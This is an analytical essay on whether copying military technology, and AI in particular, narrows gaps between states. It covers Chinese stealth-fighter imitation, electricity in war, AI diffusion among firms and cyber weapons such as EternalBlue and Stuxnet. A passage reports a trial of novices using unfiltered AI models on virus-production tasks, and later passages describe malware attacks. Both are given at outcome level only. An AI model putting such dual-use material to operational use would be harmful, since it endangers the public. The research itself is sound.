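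He thought the United States was at risk. The US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had been relatively hesitant to invest in drones. The US Navy's experimental X-47B drone could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The navy paid for the MQ-25, a drone that refuels aircraft with pilots, instead of developing the X-47B into an armed aircraft. The MQ-25 helps pilots do their existing job, some of which an armed successor to the X-47B might have taken away.

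Being a challenger does not guarantee that an armed force will adapt, as the Soviet navy found. Horowitz expects armed forces to adapt more easily if they are younger, spend heavily on research and have a broad idea of their critical task. He also admits that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried. The theory gives only rough guidance on which of today's armies are the right sort, though it is easy to say in hindsight that Prussia's was.

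If copying is easy and reorganising is hard, the ranking of states may change a good deal without any levelling.

### What China got from the F-22's plans

Horowitz focuses mainly on the armed force that uses a weapon, while Gilli and Gilli look at the industry that builds it. They count Horowitz among the scholars who think copying a particular technology is fairly easy. In their view, an imitator saves time and money only if it can fairly easily acquire the skills and facilities for using foreign designs, and if the innovator's know-how spreads fairly quickly. They argue that both conditions held around 1900 but that the growing complexity of weapons has since undermined them.

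A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible conflicts between components grows even faster. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n components, so 300 components make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 make about 45 billion. The components in most pairs don't affect each other, but somebody has to know which ones do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

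Gilli and Gilli use the term absorptive capacity for the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and past experience that an imitator needs before it can use foreign designs. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union eventually bought suitable machines from a Japanese company, in breach of Western export controls. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

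Much of the knowledge is also tacit, and no single person has all of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring only a fraction of their knowledge. Even the country that developed the knowledge can lose it. When the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process from the 1980s, and nearly all the staff who knew it had left. The work took ten years and more than $90 million.

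Their main evidence is a comparison of two imitators. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design and obstructed German research on turbines. Germany still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years, partly by drawing on the steelmaker Krupp and the German chemical industry. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German fire was almost as accurate as British fire, with 2.3 per cent of shots hitting their targets compared with 2.45 per cent.

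China found it much easier to get information about the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of US stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117, an older American stealth aircraft, that had crashed in Serbia, and Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble a modern Russian fighter. From 2010 to 2015, China spent about $22 billion developing a jet engine.

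China commissioned its J-20 stealth fighter in 2017, about twenty years after starting work, which is roughly how long the F-22 had taken. The J-20 still lacked the engines its designers had intended, and Gilli and Gilli judged it easier to detect than the F-22. They cite estimates that it cost $100–120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22. That is a saving of 16 to 30 per cent (they put it at 14 to 20), which is small given that China had stolen the plans.

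The comparison rests on only two cases, and Robert Farley objected in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required cutting-edge research. He thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern equivalent, and China seemed to have mastered those more effectively than stealth. If he is right, the contrast between the two cases may reflect the difference between assembling known parts and inventing new ones more than the difference between 1906 and 2005.

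Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the science of stealth had long been public. In 1962 a Soviet physicist explained in a scientific journal how to reduce radar reflections, yet the United States was still unrivalled in stealth more than half a century later. This is a good argument against the view that published ideas are enough, but it doesn't really answer Farley's point that some weapons are much easier to imitate than others.

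Gilli and Gilli's evidence about the J-20 is also old now, and parts of it were limited from the start. They had little information about the aircraft's radar and combat software and inferred its weakness from reported problems with the flight controls. A more recent commentary in The National Interest, *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters*, calls Chinese aircraft "near-peer" and says their electronics lag behind those of the F-22 and F-35 but are comparable. This is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's claim that China couldn't catch up cheaply and quickly by copying, since they never claimed it was bound to fail.

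### A drawing and a finished model

Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, unlike someone who steals a fighter's drawings and still has to build the aircraft. The thief needs the developer's tacit knowledge only to build the next version. The argument that complexity makes military technology hard to copy is therefore much weaker for a model that works more or less by itself, such as one that looks for flaws in software or summarises intercepted messages.

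Copying the software is not enough when the AI is part of a complicated weapon. The F-117's shape was so bad for flying that without its flight control software it "could not even taxi straight," according to Gilli and Gilli. That software drew on more than twenty years of work, and engineers then had to adapt it to this particular aircraft. An exact copy would be useless or even harmful in a different aircraft. Gilli and Gilli expect that states will likewise have to invest in many disciplines and learn by trial and error how to fit AI into their weapons.

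Some weapons are much simpler than a stealth fighter. A small drone with a camera, a commercial chip and a downloaded model has few parts, and engineers can buy most of them. Building one fits Farley's case of assembling things that already exist, and a follower could plausibly do it in months. The same follower might need decades to build an aircraft that uses AI to evade an enemy's fighters. Gilli and Gilli's theory therefore predicts slow imitation for some military uses of AI and hardly applies to others.

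### Data, institutions and judgement

Commercial AI works well under conditions that an army doesn't get by copying the software. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, points out that AI depends on plentiful data and many opportunities for training, and that the companies that sell it operate under the rule of law. War is rare and unpredictable, and much of the information is missing. An online shop can learn from yesterday's purchases, but an army may go decades without a major war, and its enemy will try to act in ways the army's software doesn't predict.

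A copied model contains some of what it learned from the leader's data, but that data may not suit the follower's needs. If China stole an American model trained to recognise Chinese armoured vehicles, it would have to retrain the model on pictures of American ones. For that it would need its own sensors and people who can label the pictures. A poorer army that has fought recently may have more of this data than a rich one that hasn't.

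Lindsay also criticises the idea that AI simply takes the place of soldiers. When a new technology replaces an old one, it usually makes other things, which economists call complements, more valuable. People who replaced their horses with cars, for example, also needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops. The military complements of AI include people who maintain the software, commanders who know what they want from it, and procedures that turn its output into orders.

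Judgement is one of these complements. Critics of machine learning complain that a model can find a pattern without understanding why it might matter to people. A model may correctly identify a lorry behind enemy lines, but whether the lorry is worth a scarce missile depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. Two armies with the same model but different commanders may therefore get very different results.

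Lindsay's historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s for a largely automated defence against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on it because he thought nobody could write software that would work. The programmers would have to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change some of them when it attacked. Nobody could test the system realistically before the war it was meant for. Parnas observed that military software became reliable only because people fixed it in the field. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and engineers wrote debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A nuclear attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs.

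Most military AI doesn't have to work the first time. If a drone's software misses half its targets this week, engineers can change it before next week, and an army that does this quickly gets better results from the same original file. So Parnas's argument counts against fully automatic systems that do have to work the first time. For other systems, it suggests that an armed force needs good programmers close to the fighting.

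### Can AI supply the missing expertise?

If AI can do the work of the missing experts, a follower may not need to train them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* made this argument about hackers, and it could also apply to engine designers, mechanics and staff officers. Some knowledge that seems tacit may be written down but hard to find. A model trained on every manual and repair forum could give an inexperienced engineer much of what a colleague with thirty years' experience knows. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them, but AI has improved greatly since then.

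Biologists have tested the idea more directly than armed forces have, because governments worry that AI could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The evidence is mixed. According to an analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and current models can accurately guide someone through producing a live virus. The review also reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer tasks as novices with only the internet. Many of the laboratory and field scientists interviewed in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) were sceptical that AI could match people who judge a problem by sight, touch and smell.

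*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants chosen at random could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They all worked on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

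Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help with some individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, but this didn't lead more people to finish.

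Part of the trouble was that the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. The users may account for the rest, since novices can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach skills like keeping a sample sterile better than text does, which is roughly what we would expect if the missing knowledge is tacit.

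However, the result for the core sequence is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of its level without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty still included no benefit. Newer models may well do better, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case.

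The differences between a state and the people in this trial matter more than the age of the models. A state can hire people who already have some training and are better able to notice when a model is wrong, and it can give them years instead of weeks. It can also put them in teams, so that the few who succeed teach the others. Five of the 76 people in the internet group finished without AI, so a state that employed the whole group would have had five instructors for the other 71. But the trial provided a working laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. A state trying to build a jet engine or a new kind of command system has to arrange all of that itself.

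AI may therefore help a state with half-trained engineers considerably more than it helped these novices, but nobody has shown this for weapons production or military staff work. The leading state's engineers would have the same help, and they would start with more experience of judging a model's output.

The Royal Navy didn't lack expertise either. A modern AI model could have explained the case for the aircraft carrier very well in the 1920s, but the navy would still have needed admirals who had made their careers in battleships to accept it.

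## Why equal access to a technology has brought unequal gains

An armed force depends on its own officers but also on civilian firms and universities, which train most of its engineers, make much of its equipment and are usually the first to find uses for a new commercial technology. Scholars disagree about whether this dependence helps weaker states catch up or leaves them further behind.

### Drezner's case for levelling

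Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, expects general-purpose technologies, which find uses almost everywhere, to have "a greater leveling effect than prestige tech" such as space programmes. A space programme has very high fixed costs, which a government usually pays. Private companies dominate general-purpose technologies, where fixed costs are lower. These companies also want as many customers as possible, including foreign ones, so follower countries should get the technology sooner.

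That comparison could hold even if a general-purpose technology widened the gap between states, as long as a space programme would widen it more.

AI only partly fits Drezner's description. Private companies dominate it, but fixed costs are low only for a follower that copies an existing model instead of training its own.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

A general-purpose technology keeps improving for a long time, has many different uses in many industries, and delivers its full benefits only after other technologies have changed to suit it. Economists usually give the steam engine, electricity and the computer as examples. Ding and Dafoe explain that screws don't qualify because almost every industry uses them for the same purpose, to fasten things together.

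In an interview with EIG (2024), an American research group, Jeffrey Ding suggests a simple test of which of two technologies is more general. He says advances in AI will transform the electric vehicle industry, while advances in electric vehicles aren't transforming AI. By this test, AI is the more general technology.

These technologies take so long to raise productivity mainly because other technologies have to change too. A 19th-century factory had one large steam engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts saved very little energy. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories. In American manufacturing, electric motors accounted for just under 5 per cent of installed horsepower in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. The full productivity gains didn't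 come until the 1920s, about forty years after the first practical dynamos and light bulbs.

Rich countries with the same access to a technology can also differ considerably in how much they use it. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005, although Japanese firms could buy excellent computers and also made them.

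### What electricity did for armed forces

Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces much as they change economies. They expect the effects to be broad, to take decades, and to come partly through industry. Their evidence is the history of electricity in war from the mid-19th century to the end of the First World War.

Electricity changed warfare a great deal through ordinary uses such as searchlights, telephones, radio and electric firing of guns. Electrical equipment let a single officer on a battleship direct all the heavy guns at a distant target, which was a large part of the Dreadnought's advantage over earlier ships. People at the time mostly expected electrical super-weapons. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. Even experts failed to predict which uses would matter.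 Bradley Fiske, the US Navy's leading electrical inventor, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Adoption was slow even in the best navies. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half its battle fleet could fire its guns from a central position. It fitted ships with radio in 1900 and had what one historian called a "patchy global network" by 1914. Germany didn't equip its air force with a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Some of the delay came from officers protecting their positions, as adoption capacity theory predicts. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

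Electricity also helped armies that hardly used it themselves, because it let factories mass-produce weapons. Ding and Dafoe give the example of Britain, which had 154 aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year four years later. They also cite Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. His result concerns economic development in general, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of electricity.

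Horowitz and Drezner think commercial development helps a technology spread. Ding and Dafoe reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if civilian firms make most of the progress, an armed force benefits mainly through its connections to those firms, and some armed forces have far better connections than others.

The US Army's experience illustrates how strong this dependence can be. Before the First World War, an army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also ran its coastal forts on direct current while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Maintaining a separate system became so expensive that the army eventually accepted the civilian standard.

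### British and Russian electricity, and their submarines

If this theory is right, a state with a weak civilian electrical industry should fall behind in military electrification generally, even if it does well with particular weapons. Ding and Dafoe test this by comparing Britain and Russia, two great powers that could buy electrical equipment on the world market.

They measure the civilian industry mainly by electricity production per person between 1896 and 1940. By their calculation, Russia didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. They also examine the appeals of more than 8,000 men against conscription at a tribunal in Middlesex between 1916 and 1918. Some argued that their civilian work mattered more to the country than serving in the army would. Far more of these men worked in electrical jobs than in chemicals, steel or submarines.

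For military electrification, Ding and Dafoe rely on historians' descriptions instead of a single measure. During the First World War, Britain had effective wireless communications and electrical fire control, and its signals intelligence employed some of the country's best electrical engineers. One history of military communications places the British and Russian systems of 1914 at opposite extremes. At the Battle of Tannenberg that year, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked people who could encrypt radio messages properly, so the Germans could read detailed marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men.

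The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this by paying for research, training scientists, sending people abroad to study and subsidising Russian electrical firms. It was very good in a few areas. Its electric mines had damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian Mine School. In 1904 Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, one of the first uses of electronic warfare. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off those imports, Russian factories couldn't make the parts themselves.

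Russia's economy was less developed than Britain's in most respects, and its officers may have been bad at adopting new technology. To check whether either explains Russia's poor results with electricity, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which both navies adopted in the same period. Submarines were at least as disruptive as electricity but had almost no civilian uses. If either explanation was right, Russia should have done equally badly with submarines.

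Russia seems to have done better with submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines when the First World War began, some of them as good as the best foreign designs, and in 1912 it had launched the world's first submarine minelayer. Its submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea. In the Baltic, its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, compared with a total of 15 for British submarines there. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia was closer to Britain in submarines than in electrification.

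### What one pair of countries can prove

The comparison is fairly convincing evidence that a state can master one difficult weapon without mastering a technology that affects everything its forces do. It is much weaker evidence that the civilian industry was the cause.

Submarines are an imperfect control because they run on electric motors when submerged. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a note that one of the main weaknesses of Russian submarines was their dependence on German diesel-electric engines. This dependence supports the claim that Russia needed a better electrical industry but undermines the contrast between the two technologies.

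The gaps in submarines and electrification also have no common scale. Eight ships is about half of 15, so someone could use the same figures to argue that Russia was far behind in submarines. The number of ships a submarine fleet sinks depends on how many boats it has and how many targets pass by. The evidence on electrification consists of production figures and historians' judgements, which can't be compared directly with counts of ships sunk.

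Electricity production per person may exaggerate Russia's weakness. Most Russians lived in villages, which lowers the national average however electrified the factories of St Petersburg were. An army's supply of engineers depends on how many the country has in total, so output per person is at best a rough guide to the technical help available. Tannenberg also compares Russia with Germany rather than Britain, and armies lose battles for many reasons.

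A stronger test would cover many armed forces and check whether any states with weak electrical industries still used radio well. Finding a few would suggest that good organisation can make up for a weak industry. Ding and Dafoe themselves acknowledge that a single case can support only limited generalisation.

In Ding and Dafoe's theory, a general-purpose technology reinforces the existing ranking of armed forces if the strongest ones also have the strongest civilian industries behind them. If a challenger has the better industry, the theory predicts that the challenger will gain ground. The prediction for China and the United States therefore depends on how good each country's AI industry is and how well its armed forces work with that industry. Ding and Dafoe cite a 2013 book that found weak links between China's military and civilian information technology sectors, but that evidence is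 too old to settle the matter.

The theory makes a clearer prediction for states with hardly any AI industry. They can download the same models as everyone else, but should get less military benefit from them. Some may be able to rely on an ally's industry instead. Russia's dependence on imports hurt it most after the war interrupted them, so a small state whose suppliers are reliable allies might do better than a larger one that has to manage alone.

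### Two centuries of arrival and use

Economists have evidence on many more countries, though it concerns production, not war. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses data from 139 countries on 25 major technologies invented over the past 200 years to distinguish how late a technology arrives in a country from how much the country then uses it.

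Their method starts from the observation that a technology tends to spread along a curve of similar shape everywhere. Take the number of telephone lines relative to the size of each economy. If one country gets telephones 20 years after another and then uses them just as heavily, its curve looks the same but lies 20 years to the right. If it gets them at the same time and uses half as many, its curve starts at the same date but lies lower. In simplified form,

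log(use ÷ GDP) = a + f(t − D),

where f is the common curve, t is the date, D is the country's adoption lag and a is the intensity with which it uses the technology. The full model also adjusts for the effect of income on demand, so a country doesn't get a low score simply for being too poor to buy telephones.

Countries adopted the technologies an average of 42 years after their invention. Countries outside the West used them about 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries did. Over two centuries, the difference in adoption lags between rich and poor countries shrank, which supports the view that technologies now reach followers sooner. But the difference in intensity grew and is larger for recent inventions than for old ones.

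These differences are large enough to explain much of the gap in income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri put the actual growth of the gap at a factor of 3.9. When they put their estimates of lags and intensity into a model of economic growth, the gap grew by a factor of 2.9, about three-quarters as much. The late arrival of technologies explained a significant part of the divergence in the 19th century, while weaker use of them explained the divergence in the 20th.

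The figures for "Western" countries call for some caution because the group includes Japan, which started as a follower and caught up. Counting it among the leaders makes the remaining followers look worse. Comin and Mestieri report that the model also reproduces the pattern when they group countries by continent or income, so the classification probably doesn't account for the whole result.

They don't try to explain why use diverged. Their model allows for several causes, including taxes, interest groups that obstruct a technology, and a lack of things the technology needs, such as roads for lorries. Some of these have military equivalents. For example, an AI model that finds targets is less useful to an army without digital maps or reliable communications.

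Many of the technologies in the study were physical goods, which a country can't copy the way it can copy software. Poor countries' low use of telephones therefore doesn't prove that they will make little use of software.

### Firms with the same software

Evidence on companies comes closer to the case of software. *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) compared the world's most productive firms with all the others. In the 2000s almost any firm could buy computers, internet access and business software, yet the leading firms pulled further ahead in output per worker throughout the decade. The result holds after accounting for how much equipment each firm had and how far its prices exceeded its costs.

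The gap grew most in information and communication services. A firm with a slightly better program can sell it to the whole market at hardly any extra cost, so cheap copying can help the best firm take customers from its competitors. Similarly, in the example of two states searching for enemy vehicles, the leader gained because it had more drones and chips to use with the same model.

The comparison with armed forces is limited because some of the leading firms' advantage may come from legal protection that a leading military doesn't have. The study also measures productivity, not access to particular programs, so it can't show that any two firms had identical tools.

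In the OECD edition of *The Best versus the Rest*, Andrews and his colleagues suggest that it may have become more expensive for lagging firms to move from an economy based on production to one based on ideas, or that new competitors may face higher barriers. The OECD's *The best vs the rest* (2017) reports that the gap widened much more in industries where governments had done least to increase competition. Policy is therefore part of the reason lagging firms have struggled to catch up, and a change in policy may affect how well they do so.

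Competition seems to speed up adoption by states too. *Technological change and the international system* examines two hundred years of adoption and finds that countries take up new technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. It argues that leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to pass policies that promote adoption. A state that feels threatened may therefore adopt military AI faster than peacetime averages suggest.

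### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that assessments of China give too much weight to who invents things first. He distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through an economy. The two often go together, but Ding thinks observers overestimated the Soviet Union after the Second World War because it was much better at innovation than at diffusion.

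To compare China with the United States, he divided the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a widely used ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. Research spending by a country's top three firms, for example, counts as innovation, while links between universities and businesses count as diffusion. The two countries were almost level on the innovation indicators for 2020, with an average rank of 13.8 for China and 11.9 for the United States. On the diffusion indicators, China's average rank was 47.2 and the United States' was 26.9.

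China also trailed the United States on other measures of technology use. In 2018 American firms had an average cloud computing adoption rate of over 85 per cent, more than double the Chinese rate. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States.

These figures are five to ten years old, and China may have changed a lot since. Average ranks are also crude, since many countries can have nearly the same score. Ding also counts universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. China had 29 in 2020–21 and the United States had 159. But a university can train people to use AI without publishing at such conferences, so this count seems to measure innovation more than diffusion.

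Ding also told the committee that China was "years, not months" behind its competitors in large language models. By the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind. His forecast that the American lead would endure has held so far, but the lead is much shorter than he thought. The shorter lead doesn't weaken his argument about diffusion, which if anything matters more when two countries have models of similar quality.

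ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* made that argument in 2023, but unlike Ding, it predicted that the Western lead in AI would disappear through open publication, espionage and the movement of researchers. It argued that if the best models became equally accessible in China and the West, success would depend on who put them to use. Its historical example is the late 19th-century United States, which trailed Germany in chemical inventions but trained more chemical engineers to apply them.

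Ding warned the committee that his argument concerns economic growth more than military power, where it may be right to give more weight to innovation. A secret weapon can matter in war even if only a few units have it. But he added that a military may be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its forces. He and Dafoe expect a wide supply of competent AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers, because those engineers have to adapt general models to many different military jobs.

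### How quickly firms are taking up AI

A US Census Bureau survey of American businesses gives the clearest recent measure of how fast AI spreads among organisations that can all get it. The survey, discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026), found that about 18 per cent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026.

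That is an increase of 6 percentage points a year. Electric motors' share of horsepower in American manufacturing rose by about 2.5 points a year between 1899 and 1919. A share of horsepower is not the same measure as a share of firms, but AI seems to be spreading faster than electricity did. Even so, more than three-quarters of firms in the country with the leading models still didn't use it. If AI use kept growing by 6 points a year, half of firms would use it by early 2031. New technologies often spread faster in the middle of their rise, so this could easily happen sooner.

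The survey counts a firm that uses AI to write an occasional advertisement the same as one that has reorganised around AI. In Comin and Mestieri's terms, it provides some evidence of the technology's arrival but very little of the intensity of its use.

A firm that adopts AI can write far more code without releasing much more software. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly, so users didn't seem to want the extra software.

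A simple model shows how so much of the gain can disappear. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part k times as fast without affecting the rest. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If k is 2.8, a 30 per cent rise in releases implies that s is about 0.36. The other 64 per cent of the work might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only about 56 per cent unless the rest of the work also got faster. These figures are only illustrative, because the model assumes that more coding activity means faster coding and that each release contains as much code as before.

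An armed force has the same problem when a model finds targets faster than officers can check them or gunners can fire. It can buy more guns or require fewer people to approve each strike, but it can't get either by downloading a better model.

### Does AI install itself?

Electricity may be a poor guide to AI. Before a factory could use electric motors, somebody had to build power stations, string wires and make the motors. AI arrives over the internet and runs on computers that people already own or can rent. Unlike an electric motor, it can also do some of the work of installing itself, by writing the code that connects it to older programs, converting badly organised records and teaching employees how to use it.

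Ding and Dafoe note that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, about four decades after the breakthroughs of the early 2010s that they say began the current wave. They also acknowledge evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time to produce large productivity gains. The forty-year delay looks like the weakest part of the comparison, because AI needs much less new infrastructure than electricity did and its prices have fallen quickly.

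Faster adoption would shorten the leader's advantage even if it sped up leaders and followers by the same proportion. In the earlier example, a rival copied a model after 6 months and needed 60 months to adopt it, while the leader needed 24, so the leader's advantage lasted 42 months. If AI halves both adoption times, the rival is ready after 36 months and the leader after 12, so the advantage lasts 24 months. This is probably the best reason to think AI could narrow the gap between states more than electricity did.

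But the leader may gain more from AI in those 24 months than it would have from electricity in 42 months, because AI is improving so quickly. The leader may also find installation easier, because more of its sensors, records and communications may already be digital, and a model can connect itself only to those that are. An army that keeps its maintenance records on paper has to digitise them before AI can help much.

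Wiring explains only part of the delay in adopting electricity. Senior officers held up the US Navy's use of radio, and easier installation probably wouldn't have changed their minds. Software firms have fewer of these problems than a navy because their employees understand the tools and their work is already digital. If even they turned a large rise in coding into only a modest rise in releases, a military headquarters will probably find it harder to benefit from such tools.

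Comin and Mestieri's results also suggest that a technology can arrive quickly and still be used unequally, since adoption lags shrank over the same two centuries in which differences in how intensively countries used technologies grew. Faster arrival of AI therefore wouldn't by itself make the gains more equal. The objection is stronger where AI can do the whole job, as it may be able to in some cyberattacks, because the follower then has much less to reorganise.

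## Cyber weapons, where copying comes closest to sufficing

A cyber weapon is software that breaks into other people's computers to spy, steal or do damage. Cyber weapons are the strongest case for the argument that copying spreads military power quickly, because an attacker needs little besides the software. An attack program runs on an ordinary computer, travels over networks that others maintain and uses the victim's own machines to do its damage. This is largely why Nye thought barriers to entry were low. If copying cyber weapons gives weaker states little lasting power, copying software probably gives them even less where they also need ships and factories.

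### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online with other NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

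On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world. It locked the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. Within a few days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British health department later put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The American and British governments attributed the attack to North Korea.

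NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. The same two governments attributed it to the Russian military. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had hidden it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid couldn't get their files back. It spread to foreign companies that did business in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

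### What the copy left out

EternalBlue is about as good an example as the levelling argument could have, as far as possession goes. Within four weeks of the leak, North Korea, one of the poorest states in the world, was using a tool built by one of the richest intelligence agencies. It paid nothing for the tool and needed no industrial facility comparable to a shipyard.

North Korea gained little from WannaCry, though. The program spread to whatever vulnerable computers it could reach, including those in English hospitals, which North Korea had no obvious reason to attack. The known ransom payments totaled only about $140,000. On the first day, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in the program, which turned out to stop most of the spread.

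The GRU did far more damage, but it also added more to what it copied. It had already broken into the accounting software company, which gave it a way into firms all over Ukraine, and NotPetya had other ways of spreading that worked even on computers with the patch. The GRU still couldn't control where the damage went. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state-controlled oil company Rosneft.

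The copies also lost value quickly. General Electric could still use its drawings after they were stolen, but EternalBlue also became much less useful to the NSA after it leaked, because careful organisations installed the patch once the flaw was public. Criminals went on using EternalBlue for years against computers whose owners hadn't installed it. The tool therefore stayed useful longest against the worst-defended victims, who are seldom the ones a rival's armed forces most want to reach.

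A state that uses a cyber weapon can also give the target a chance to copy it, which is true of few other weapons. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA attack.

### Stuxnet and the staff behind a cyber force

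EternalBlue was a general tool for getting into Windows computers, but Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, had a single target, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. It damaged the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to get software onto machines that had no internet connection. According to press reports, they also had centrifuges of the same type to practise on.

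Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because weapons like Stuxnet are so complicated to build. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton calculated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She argued that precise physical damage can be very expensive to cause, and that attackers usually succeed because organisations manage their defences badly and most attackers have simpler goals, such as stealing files.

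Slayton also found that both sides probably valued the stakes at about a hundred times what they spent. Stuxnet's high cost would therefore not have deterred the United States, but a state that couldn't get the money or the centrifuges could not have built it.

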